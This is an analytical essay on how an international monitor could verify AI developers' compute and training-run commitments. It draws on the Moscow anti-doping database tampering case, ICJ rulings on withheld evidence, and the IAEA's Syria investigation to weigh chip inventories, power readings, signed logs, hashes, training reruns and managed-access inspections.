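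The fullest account of the case is the Court of Arbitration for Sport's 2020 award, CAS (2020), which established what happened next. WADA's technical team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on access conditions. The same day, the laboratory's system administrator set the server's clock back to November 2015, deleted and created files, and removed the log entries that recorded this. At least 450 backups disappeared. Another command filled the free space on a disk with zeros, which destroys any remnants of deleted files.

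Between 1 and 9 January 2019, another 19,982 files and folders disappeared. On 8 January the administrator set the clock back to May 2015 and replaced the database with an older version, which then looked as if it had been there since that date. When he tried to restore the correct date, he mixed up the day and the month, so the clock jumped to 1 August 2019.

According to CAS, WADA's experts were finally allowed in on 10 January and copied more than 23 terabytes of data over eight days. On 16 January, while they were still at work, somebody formatted a disk on a second server.

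In August 2019 Russian experts pointed WADA to messages that laboratory staff had sent each other through the database. These seemed to show Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director who had exposed the doping scheme, plotting with colleagues to extort money from athletes by faking positive tests. WADA's experts compared the messages in the Moscow copy of the database with those in the whistleblower's earlier copy. Three messages differed between the two, ten appeared only in the Moscow copy, and 25 appeared only in the whistleblower's copy.

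In one case, the earlier copy showed a colleague's message as "Tim, we will soon be giving it." In the Moscow version, a different person described making samples look dirty so that athletes would bring "bonuses". WADA (2021) concluded that the false messages were fabricated to frame Rodchenkov. Some of the messages missing from the Moscow version incriminated a laboratory employee who had since become a key witness against him.

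### What the arbitrators accepted and what they reduced

RUSADA had reason to object to the whistleblower's copy, because nobody had shown RUSADA where the copy had been between 2015 and October 2017. WADA withheld some files and the custody documents because they could have exposed a confidential witness, and the arbitrators refused to order their release. RUSADA's forensic expert argued that WADA's whole analysis assumed an unverifiable copy was genuine.

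The arbitrators dealt with this by first setting the copy aside. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something else overwrites them, and WADA's experts recovered fragments from the disks they had copied in Moscow. One was a log with the original wording of the three altered messages. The altered messages also had identification numbers out of sequence, and two of the new texts were too long for the space the old ones had occupied, so the database had stored them in pieces. CAS found that this evidence was enough to prove the three alterations.

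The recovered fragments also matched the whistleblower's copy, which persuaded the arbitrators to accept the copy as support for the other 35 changes. RUSADA's expert replied "I don't have any explanation" when a lawyer for WADA asked him for even a theoretical explanation of how those older messages could be in the deleted space on Moscow's disks if they had never been real.

Russia offered innocent explanations for the rest. The administrator wrote that he had turned the clock back to stabilise a faulty system and deleted log entries to avoid confusing his actions with system errors. He did not appear at the hearing, where WADA's lawyers could have questioned him, and the arbitrators gave his statement very little weight. According to The Sports Integrity Initiative (2021), Russian investigators blamed Rodchenkov for altering the database remotely. But the last recorded remote access was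 in June 2016, and the alterations dated from the winter of 2018–19. In October 2019 Russia supplied another hard drive to support its account. WADA's experts found that somebody had altered its contents in the days before the handover, and RUSADA did not rely on it.

CAS needed only a balance of probabilities because the case was against an agency, not an athlete, but it said the evidence also met the stricter general standard of Swiss law. It did not decide who had ordered the tampering. Russia's Investigative Committee had controlled the laboratory, and WADA did not accuse RUSADA of touching the data. RUSADA was still liable because it had accepted a duty to ensure that authentic data was delivered.

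WADA had asked for four years of sanctions, which would have kept the Russian flag and anthem out of the Olympic Games and world championships. CAS imposed two years on 17 December 2020. Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'* reported that this period covered the next two Games but not Paris in 2024. Russian athletes could still compete as neutrals and make limited use of the national colours and the name Russia. The arbitrators called the alterations "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen" and considered the length of the sanctions separately, as a question of proportionality, so the reduction did not reflect doubt about the evidence. RUSADA (2021) still rejected the findings on the data in January 2021 but did not appeal.

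### Why someone else needs an earlier copy or fingerprint

A record held by the accused is strong evidence only if someone else has an earlier copy or fingerprint of it. The arbitrators could prove some of the tampering without the whistleblower's copy, but only because whoever did it had left fragments behind. An AI monitor should not rely on such mistakes, because if every fragment had been overwritten with zeros, the case about the messages would have depended almost entirely on a file whose history WADA would not disclose.

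The monitor also should not assume that announcing that it holds the records will deter tampering. WADA announced in November 2017 that it had the database, and somebody still rewrote the messages a year later.

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a modern formula nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A fingerprint also reveals almost nothing about a large file's contents, so an AI laboratory could send the monitor a fingerprint of its records every evening without giving away any secrets.

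If the Moscow laboratory had done this, WADA could have checked the database in minutes and would not have needed an anonymous source. A single fingerprint for the whole database would have shown only that something had changed, but a separate fingerprint for each message would have identified the three altered messages and the ten new ones, and shown that 25 were missing.

However, a fingerprint shows only whether a file has changed since the laboratory sent it. The Moscow laboratory was reporting false results long before anyone altered the database, and those reports would have matched their fingerprints. The monitor still has to compare records with something the record-keeper does not control.

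### The evidence an AI monitor could use

Shih and colleagues divide the methods for checking AI commitments into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In practice, they differ in what a monitor has to trust. Oversight depends on people who count chips, visit sites and read files. Proof depends on a calculation that the monitor can check or repeat. Infrastructure-based verification depends on equipment in the data centre that records activity as it happens, such as a secure chip or a device on the network.

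| Evidence | What it shows | Who controls it | Maturity in late 2026 | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory (oversight) | the most a site could compute | the operator, though sellers have records | inspectors could start now, but no body collects lists | missing chips broke or moved |
| Power use (infrastructure) | how busy the site was | the operator and the electricity supplier | meters are routine, reading the workload from them is not | the chips were serving customers |
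| Signed logs (infrastructure) | what the chips did and when | the operator's equipment | usable, but not secure against a state | a gap came from a fault |
| Stored fingerprints (proof) | that a file has not changed since a date | the developer makes them, the monitor keeps them | mature method, no general duty to deposit | someone converted the file to a new format |
| Reruns of training steps (proof) | that a declared run was as described | the monitor, with the developer's files | research stage | chips round numbers differently |
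| Tests of the finished model (oversight) | some of what the model can do | the tester | widespread but unreliable | better methods, not more computing |

### Chips and electricity

An inventory is most useful for clearing a suspect. A common AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and in training it might average 40% of that. A site with 4,000 such chips would need about two years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If somebody accuses that site of passing the threshold in three weeks, the inventory refutes the claim. With 32,000 chips, the same run would take about three months, and the inventory could not show whether the site had passed the threshold. Newer chips are several times faster, so the inventory has to include the type of chip as well as the number.

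In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes a confidential list that would cover processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, modelled on the itemised inventories that nuclear facilities send to the International Atomic Energy Agency. She considers the idea hardly feasible for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

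Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips almost immediately, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, which is based on a 2024 paper by two of the institute's researchers. Inspectors could also check a chip's rough location remotely by having a server at a known place send it a signal and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, which existing chips cannot reliably protect against a well-resourced attacker.

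An accurate inventory of one building may also miss most of a training run. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume as a precaution that developers will be able to spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case the monitor has to add up the inventories of small sites as well as large ones.

Electricity use can show whether chips on the list were idle. Second-by-second readings can sometimes also distinguish training from serving customers, which monthly bills cannot do. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and pause together to exchange results, while demand from customers follows the time of day. If inspectors can watch a few known workloads at a site, they can learn the pattern of electricity use each one produces.

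MIRI cautions that indirect methods such as power readings are hard to make reliable against an operator who wants to mislead the monitor. Changes in training make the readings harder to interpret even when the operator is honest. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces large numbers of answers and a program scores them. A model also produces answers when it serves customers, so the power readings for training and customer use can look similar.

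### Signed logs and stored fingerprints

A signed log works a little like the OPCW's numbered seals. The chip, or a device on the network, records what it did and adds a signature that only its secret key can produce. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so removing an entry breaks the chain, and rebuilding the chain requires the key. If the monitor holds the latest fingerprint, it can detect changes to earlier entries, even by someone who has the key. Moscow's administrator could set a clock back and delete the evidence because nobody outside the building was keeping track of his log.

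The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify and reports from the hardware itself among the options for checking developers, and says self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, agrees that developers need not be the only ones to hold such records. Support for the idea from both the UN and a Chinese university is encouraging, but it does not show that those who would have to let inspectors into their data centres would agree.

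The monitor can then compare recorded chip use with the number of chips an operator has. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a technical secretariat that checks tamper-evident records of chip use against inventories and asks for access when they do not match. For example, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If the signed logs cover 270,000 chip-days, 30,000 are unaccounted for. At the speed above, the chips could have performed about 10^24 operations in that time, a hundredth of the California threshold. The monitor should ask about the gap, but it could not use that evidence to accuse the operator of passing the threshold.

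Gaps also have ordinary causes, such as a crashed recorder or a week of maintenance. The monitor can judge such an explanation more easily if it has a second measurement, such as electricity use. If the building was idle when a recorder failed, the failure is unremarkable. If the building was drawing full power and only the recorders on the largest cluster failed, the operator has more to explain.

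Better logs can also reveal more than the operator wants to disclose. Daley says that even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that an adversary could learn more from stored reports later, with better analysis. He wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitor collected and kept, a property he calls "filterability". No one yet knows whether this can be built for large training clusters when a hostile state is involved. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo suggests limiting disclosure to a narrow set of claims, and combining devices such as network taps and power monitors with audits, intelligence and whistleblowers.

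Storing fingerprints of training files would take little extra work, because developers already save copies of a model's weights regularly during training so they can restart after a crash. A treaty could require them to send the monitor a fingerprint of each copy, and of the training data, on the day they save the copy. If a dispute arose a year later, the developer would have to produce files that matched the fingerprints. A mismatch would not prove fraud, because saving the same weights in a different number format also changes the fingerprint. A developer that had converted its files could show this by producing the original file and repeating the conversion.

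Fingerprints don't help with a run that the developer never mentioned. For that, the monitor depends on the bookkeeping of chips and hours.

### Rerunning part of the training

Saved copies also make it possible to check whether a developer has described a training run truthfully, in four steps:

1. During training, the developer deposits fingerprints of the saved weights and of the data used between one save and the next.
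2. After training, the monitor picks some of these segments at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those segments onto hardware that both sides trust, and the monitor checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The hardware repeats the training from the start of each segment and compares the result with the next saved copy.

The order matters. If the developer knew which segments the monitor would choose, it would only have to keep those honest.

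A small sample catches large lies. If a developer falsified 5% of 10,000 segments and the monitor reran 50, the chance that at least one false segment would be in the sample is:

> 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The reruns would use about 0.5% of the original computation. But if only one segment in a thousand were false, the same sample would include a false one about 5% of the time. A monitor that needs to detect small changes, such as a short period of training on forbidden data, would have to rerun many more segments.

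Even when a laboratory has reported a computation truthfully, a rerun will not match it exactly. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can vary, so tiny differences build up. The monitor has to allow some tolerance, and researchers have to establish how much before anyone treats a mismatch as evidence. There is also no hardware yet that the United States and China would both trust with a laboratory's model weights.

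Harack and colleagues judge that if states adopted rules about data-centre computing today, nobody could verify compliance, but that verification would become possible after about five years of serious effort. It would require purpose-built devices in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides had inspected. Until then, a monitor would have to rely mostly on inventories, meters, ordinary logs and fingerprints.

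### Tests of the finished model

When a commitment concerns what a model can do, such as helping to build a weapon, the natural evidence is a test of the model itself. The tester must first confirm that the developer has supplied the right model and not a weaker one. Some chips have a protected area that can certify which weights are running, and a stored fingerprint would let the tester compare them with the model that customers use. MIRI thinks protected areas may not withstand a determined state, and that evaluators in 2026 cannot keep up with the abilities of the models they test. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing.

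Test results are poor evidence of how much computing went into a model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on newly released Anthropic data, describes three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical scores for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5. An outsider who saw only that improvement could easily have inferred a larger pretraining run that never happened.

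### Why outside estimates of computing can mislead

Without access to logs, outsiders have to estimate a model's training computation. They may multiply the number of chips by the length of the run and the average speed the chips reached, or work from the sizes of the model and its training data. Companies keep most of these numbers secret, so outsiders have to guess them.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outside estimates of its training computation had typically been too high. Its chief science officer published the company's pretraining record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. Kaplan and his co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan's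 explanation, as reported by 机器之心, is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress.

Anthropic gave a ceiling for most of its models, not a figure for each. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the ceiling includes the later stages of training, and another commenter replied that the largest models may still exceed it. A company below a legal threshold also has an interest in saying so. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a stricter rule. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has wanted since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and expects this to affect it more than most of its competitors. That makes the statement more believable than a bare denial.

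Two careful people could reach different compute totals from the same logs because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining used to make up 90 to 99% of total compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for having one model write training material for another, and rules often do not specify whether this counts.

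Accusing a company on the basis of an estimate would be risky. Suppose an analyst estimates that a training run used 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the limit of 10^26, by multiplying three quantities that are each typically uncertain by a factor of two. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the estimate is typically uncertain by a factor of about 3.3, and the chance that the run exceeded the limit is about 82%. That would just pass the illustrative 80% threshold for naming a violator. But if such estimates are three times too high on average, the chance is only 50%.

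Asking more analysts would not fix this if they all made the same assumption about how efficiently the laboratory trains its models.

The chance of a breach depends heavily on how far the estimate exceeds the limit. If the limit were 10^25 operations, the same estimate would be 30 times the limit, and the chance of a breach would be about 97% even after correcting for the bias. A monitor could therefore use an outside estimate in a finding when the excess is many times larger than the likely error and other evidence ties the run to the company. An estimate only two or three times the limit is a good reason to ask the company for its logs.

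## What refusal of access can prove

If a company refuses a request for its logs, the monitor might draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal as evidence against the company. It might shift the burden of proof, so that the company has to prove its innocence. Or, if the company had promised to grant access, the monitor might treat the refusal as a breach in itself, whatever the logs contain.

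Suppose the monitor thinks an undeclared training run is 30% likely, and the company refuses access. An adverse inference from the refusal might raise that likelihood to 40%, which is still too low for a finding. If the refusal shifted the burden of proof to the company, the monitor would announce a breach at 30% unless the company disproved it. If refusing access were itself a breach, the monitor could report the refusal with near certainty and make no claim about the training run.

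### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In 1949 the ICJ considered how far a state's control over the evidence should count against it. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 mines in the same channel. Albania said it had known nothing about the mines.

Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help. A Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen sailors load mines onto the ships a few days before the explosions. The ICJ (1949) found this insufficient to prove such a grave charge and concluded that nobody knew who had laid the mines.

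Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges held that Albania's control of its waters did not prove this and did not shift the burden of proof. But a state that alone controls a territory also controls most of the evidence about what happens there, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The standard of proof did not change, so those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

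The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the ships laying the mines had spent at least two hours near Albanian lookout posts. After the British sweep, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the minefield, and it never opened an inquiry. The Court concluded that Albania had known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the British ships.

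In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge doubted that indirect evidence could make one state responsible to another, because such a finding affects a state's honour. If a monitor took his view, a state could avoid being found in violation by refusing all access.

Britain had withheld evidence too. It cited naval secrecy and refused to produce the orders for its ships' passage through the channel. The Court drew no separate conclusion from this refusal and judged the passage by what the ships had done.

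### Serbia's blacked-out documents

The Court was more reluctant to use a refusal against Serbia in the Bosnian genocide case of 2007. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, a body of Yugoslav leaders that dealt with military matters during the war. Serbia's copies had passages blacked out, which Serbia said were military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to produce unedited copies. It also argued that Serbia, having withheld the text, should have to prove that it was not responsible for the alleged acts of genocide.

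The ICJ rejected both requests, saying that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. The judges wrote that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions, but they drew none. They then found, without having read the full minutes, that Serbia had not controlled the forces that committed the Srebrenica genocide.

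The Court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh (2007), objected in *Application of Genocide Convention*, pointing out that the Court's statute allows it to call for documents and requires it to take formal note of a refusal. He expected the minutes to clarify both intent and attribution. He thought the Court should have responded to Serbia's refusal by shifting the burden of proof or drawing inferences more freely, as it had in the Corfu case.

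He was right that the Court should have asked for the minutes, because a large file of evidence is no substitute for a document that may address the disputed point directly. But shifting the burden of proof would have gone further than the Corfu judgment, where the judges declined to shift it. Serbia had refused Bosnia's request, but it had not defied the Court, which never ordered it to produce the minutes.

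Serbia may also have withheld the text to protect its case at the ICJ. Memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* reproduces a press article that quotes lawyers as saying a team from Belgrade had openly wanted the passages removed for that reason. If the lawyers were right, an adverse inference would have been reasonable, although the passages could have embarrassed Serbia without showing that it controlled the killings.

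In a later case between Croatia and Serbia, the ICJ (2015) stated that a party must cooperate by providing evidence it holds, but again declined to reverse the burden of proof.

### The building at Dair Alzour

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to reach a judgement about Syria after the country had refused it access for years. On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Syria cleared and levelled the site within seven weeks. In April 2008 the United States told the agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor that was not yet operating.

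Syria let inspectors visit once, on 23 June 2008. They could enter every building that remained at Dair Alzour, but Syria gave them no documents and did not let them see the debris or three other sites that might be connected. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) describes satellite images that show landscaping and the removal of large containers at those three sites shortly after the agency asked to visit.

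Samples from Dair Alzour contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria said the particles must have come from Israel's missiles, and pointed out that one sample held three particles while four others from within 30 metres held none. The IAEA thought this explanation unlikely because the particles had the wrong composition and shape. A senior UN official quoted by Arms Control Today said that nobody had found any particles of depleted uranium, the type that some munitions contain.

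Syria also said that the building was for missiles, and that the area had too little electricity and treated water for a reactor. But inspectors found pumps large enough to cool a 25-megawatt reactor and enough electricity to run them. Syria replied that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant five kilometres away. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) rejects this explanation because Syria connected the pumps to that plant only after the bombing.

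Syria argued that it did not have to provide more information because the sites were military. The IAEA answered that its agreement with Syria had no military exception, and repeatedly offered to arrange access in a way that would protect Syria's secrets. It also offered to share its satellite images, but Syria declined (IAEA 2009).

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on its design, the pumps and pipes, and the uranium. Together these would have been fairly strong evidence even if Syria had only been slow to reply. Syria had refused all access to the other three sites, and the agency said it could not give any assessment of them, so it evidently did not consider a refusal and suspicious landscaping to be enough evidence.

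### The 2011 vote and the fuel rods

On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's 35-member Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), finds Syria in breach for building an undeclared reactor and failing to provide design information. It records "serious concern" about Syria's lack of cooperation but does not list the refusal of access among the breaches.

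Some governments doubted the IAEA's case against Syria. Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* quotes a diplomat from a country that abstained as saying that "the legal basis was fragile". Diplomats from the doubting governments noted that "very likely" was not definitive and worried about the agency's reliance on other countries' intelligence.

The agency had also never demanded a special inspection, which it can do when ordinary access is inadequate. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's inspections, told Crail that a refusal of one would have "lent much more substance to the referral". Some people at the meeting seemed to agree when Hibbs asked them about this (*Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*, 2011). Both the agency and the Court in the Bosnia case made the mistake of not using a formal power to demand the evidence, so the refusals they met carried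 less weight.

The agency's judgement now looks correct. Samples from 2024 showed processed uranium at one of the three other sites, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government granted unrestricted access in June 2025. In July 2026 it told the agency that it had found undeclared nuclear material (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026).

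Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the IAEA had confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. On 1 September, the agency concluded that Assad's government had failed to declare a reactor, a plant that made its fuel and a storage site for the fuel.

Eight days later the Board closed the case without objection. The agency's report still called the building "very likely" a reactor, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026). Britain's statement to the Board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), was less cautious and said "we now know" Assad's government had built one. I find it hard to see what else 55 tonnes of uranium fuel rods could have been for.

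### Would an innocent party grant access?

Syria's case makes it tempting to argue as follows:

1. An innocent party would grant access.
2. This party refused access.
3. Therefore, this party is probably guilty.

Refusing access does not make a violation certain, because innocent parties sometimes refuse. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors during the 1990s, and many governments concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. He concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have such weapons. Saddam also had some reason to distrust the inspectors, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Iraq had broken its duty to cooperate, but the inference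 that it still had a stockpile was wrong.

The weaker premise that innocent parties refuse less often than guilty ones is more plausible. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a breach by the ratio of the guilty parties' refusal rate to the innocent parties' rate. If a breach was 20% likely before the refusal, and 90% of guilty parties and 60% of innocent ones would refuse the request, the odds increase by a factor of 1.5 and the probability rises to only 27%.

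The second premise can also be false. When the agency proposed another visit in July 2008, Syria asked to postpone it until it had made "the necessary arrangements". That turned out to be an excuse, but a government may honestly need a few weeks. A data centre's owner may also have no right to open a customer's servers, or its government may forbid it to admit foreigners. The monitor should put its request in writing, name the records and the place it wants to see, and set a deadline. It should also check that whoever receives the request has the authority to grant it.

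Even a clear refusal may not show what the party is guilty of. A Chinese laboratory suspected of an undeclared training run might keep inspectors out to hide smuggled chips. The monitor therefore has to ask whether the evidence it was refused would have settled the particular allegation. In the Corfu case, Albania's silence about the minefield suggested that it knew about the mines but did not show who had laid them.

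In Iran, the IAEA has been careful to tell governments how serious its lack of access is without claiming to know where the country's highly enriched uranium went. Its inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and it is unclear how much remains of the 440.9 kilograms that the agency estimates Iran had before the attacks. Murphy quotes the agency as calling the lack of information and access "a matter of proliferation concern".

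### Why an innocent laboratory might refuse

AI developers have unusually good reasons to keep inspectors out. A model's weights can be very expensive to produce, but a thief can copy them onto a few disks, and the developer can't get them back. A laboratory that works for an army may run classified projects on the same computers as its commercial ones. A cloud company stores records for hospitals and banks, and both its contracts and the law may forbid it to show them to outsiders.

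I expect most innocent laboratories to refuse a monitor's demand for complete access to a data centre, and a guilty laboratory can give the same reasons for refusing. Such a refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

Managed access lets inspectors check a claim without seeing unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, an inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors can choose at random which rooms to enter. If the state limits their access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has complied.

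In a data centre, managed access might work like this:

1. The monitor asks a narrow question, such as whether any one customer used more than 4,000 chips between 3 and 20 March.
2. The operator covers its screens and replaces customers' names with codes.
3. Inspectors count the chips and choose at random which racks and hours to check.
4. They compare the totals for those hours with the operator's records, which stay in the building.
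5. If the operator objects to a step, it proposes another way to answer the same question.

| Reason to refuse | How managed access helps | Reason that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could steal the weights | they see totals and never open the model's files | the totals may reveal how often the laboratory trains |
| The work is military | inspectors see the chips but not what they compute | the size of the site may be secret |
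| The records belong to customers | codes replace names, and contents stay closed | a customer may be recognisable from its usage |

This gives an innocent laboratory much less reason to refuse, but a guilty one still has reason to, because accurate totals could expose it. Suppose the offer cuts refusals by innocent laboratories from 60% to 10%, but refusals by guilty ones only from 90% to 80%. A refusal now multiplies the odds of guilt by eight instead of 1.5, so an initial 20% probability of guilt rises to 67%, still below the illustrative 80% threshold for naming a violator.

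This is why the IAEA's offers to protect Syria's secrets mattered. After Syria turned them down, it could not easily claim that it was only protecting military information.

The monitor has to offer inspection terms that an innocent party would accept. If inspectors want to plug their own device into the cluster, a laboratory may reasonably fear that the device will leak the model weights, and its refusal is then weak evidence of a violation. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues compare 31 arms control agreements and argue that deep access to AI systems and training data would be hard to implement and to justify. The monitor should therefore ask for the least access that would answer its question, and publish its offer so that undecided governments can judge whether a refusal was reasonable.

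Granting access does not prove innocence either. Syria opened Dair Alzour to inspectors after it had buried or removed most of the evidence. When the monitor requests a visit, it should immediately ask the operator to preserve its records, and it should treat any later deletions as a separate reason for suspicion.

### Inspections that do not need an accuser

Inspection powers are of little use if nobody is willing to invoke them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member state. The convention took effect in 1997, and no member demanded a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. By 2011 the IAEA had used special inspections only twice, according to Crail. Romania asked for one in 1992, and North Korea rejected one in 1993.

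A government that demands an inspection has to accuse another state openly. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states tend not to use challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. This would be a serious problem for AI inspections, since the leading developers are in the United States and China.

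Andersson Sundén and colleagues' 2026 proposal would allow inspections without an accuser. A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. They base their broader design on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but none of those treaties involved distinguishing a forbidden training run from heavy customer use.

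Wan and colleagues also favour automatic inspections. In their ranking of treaties by how intensively compliance is verified, the 1991 START I nuclear arms treaty comes first, with 58.69 out of 100. However, they gave automatic triggers extra weight in the score, so the ranking is not independent evidence that triggers work.

Automatic inspections would make refusals easier to interpret because the operator could less easily claim that a rival government had singled it out. Over time the monitor could also estimate how often innocent operators refuse by counting refusals at sites that other evidence later cleared. Any such figure, including the 10% above, is currently a guess.

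False alarms would be common, though. Suppose two of 1,000 data centres are breaking the rules. If the trigger catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites, it will flag about two guilty sites and 50 innocent ones. With managed access on offer and the refusal rates above, one or two of the guilty sites and about five of the innocent ones will refuse. A flagged site that refuses is therefore only about 22% likely to be guilty. That may be enough for the monitor to open a confidential inquiry, but not to accuse the operator of a secret training run.

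An automatic trigger cannot force a state to open the door, so the agreement should also make refusal a breach. It could say:

> The operator admits inspectors within 10 days of an automatic notice, under the agreed managed-access terms. Failure to admit them is a breach, whether or not a prohibited training run took place.

The monitor could prove a breach of the duty to grant access with a dated notice and the inspectors' record that nobody let them in. It would still have to say that it did not know whether a prohibited run had taken place.

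The penalty for refusal should be about as severe as the penalty for the suspected violation. Otherwise, a guilty operator would do better to refuse. Under anti-doping rules, for example, an athlete who refuses a test normally faces the same four-year ban as one who doped on purpose.

But a severe penalty would also fall on the five innocent operators in the example. Some of them might have secrets that the standard terms do not protect. An operator should therefore be able to ask an independent arbiter for different terms before the 10 days run out, as long as it preserves its records in the meantime.

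## Political fights over contested findings

Even when a monitor proves that a state violated an agreement, other states may do nothing. The American strategist Fred Iklé discussed this problem in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?", when governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mostly about how to detect a secret one. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a government would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

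Iklé had already sorted the possible reactions to a violation in a study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). World opinion might turn against the violator, but he expected people to forget quickly. The injured country could resume its own tests, but this would only restore the situation before the treaty. A government that expects no worse than that has little to lose by cheating, because it gets ahead if nobody notices and is merely back to even if somebody does. Iklé concluded that the injured side had to be ready to do more, such as building up its forces beyond what it would have had without a treaty, even though this would be expensive and risky.

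Better detection may do little to deter cheating if states rarely carry out their threats to punish it. Suppose a secret training run is worth 1 unit to a government, which keeps the finished model even if someone exposes the run. Other states have threatened a penalty of 5 units, but they carry out such threats only 10% of the time. If the monitor detects 90% of secret runs, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45, so the government gains by cheating. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 0.5. If detection stayed at 90% but states carried out their threats 30% of the time, the expected penalty would be 1.35, and the government would lose by cheating.

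After a monitor detects something, somebody has to decide what happened, whether it was a breach, and how to respond. Different bodies can make these decisions. At the OPCW, for example, investigators establish the facts and member states decide the rest. A government could then accept the facts and still oppose sanctions, but disputing the facts is often easier.

Roberts thought some of America's partners would rather argue about its evidence than help it punish anyone. But he thought the United States had given them reasons for doubt, for example in the 1980s, when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a poison known as "yellow rain" and failed to persuade many friendly governments.

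### The first investigation of Douma

The longest recent fight over a technical finding concerns Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed a Syrian chemical attack and bombed Syria a week later. OPCW inspectors did not reach the first site until a week after the strikes. The three governments had therefore acted before investigators established what happened, and a finding of no chemical attack would have embarrassed them.

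The OPCW's fact-finding mission had authority to decide whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not to decide who had. In its final report of March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used one, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas.

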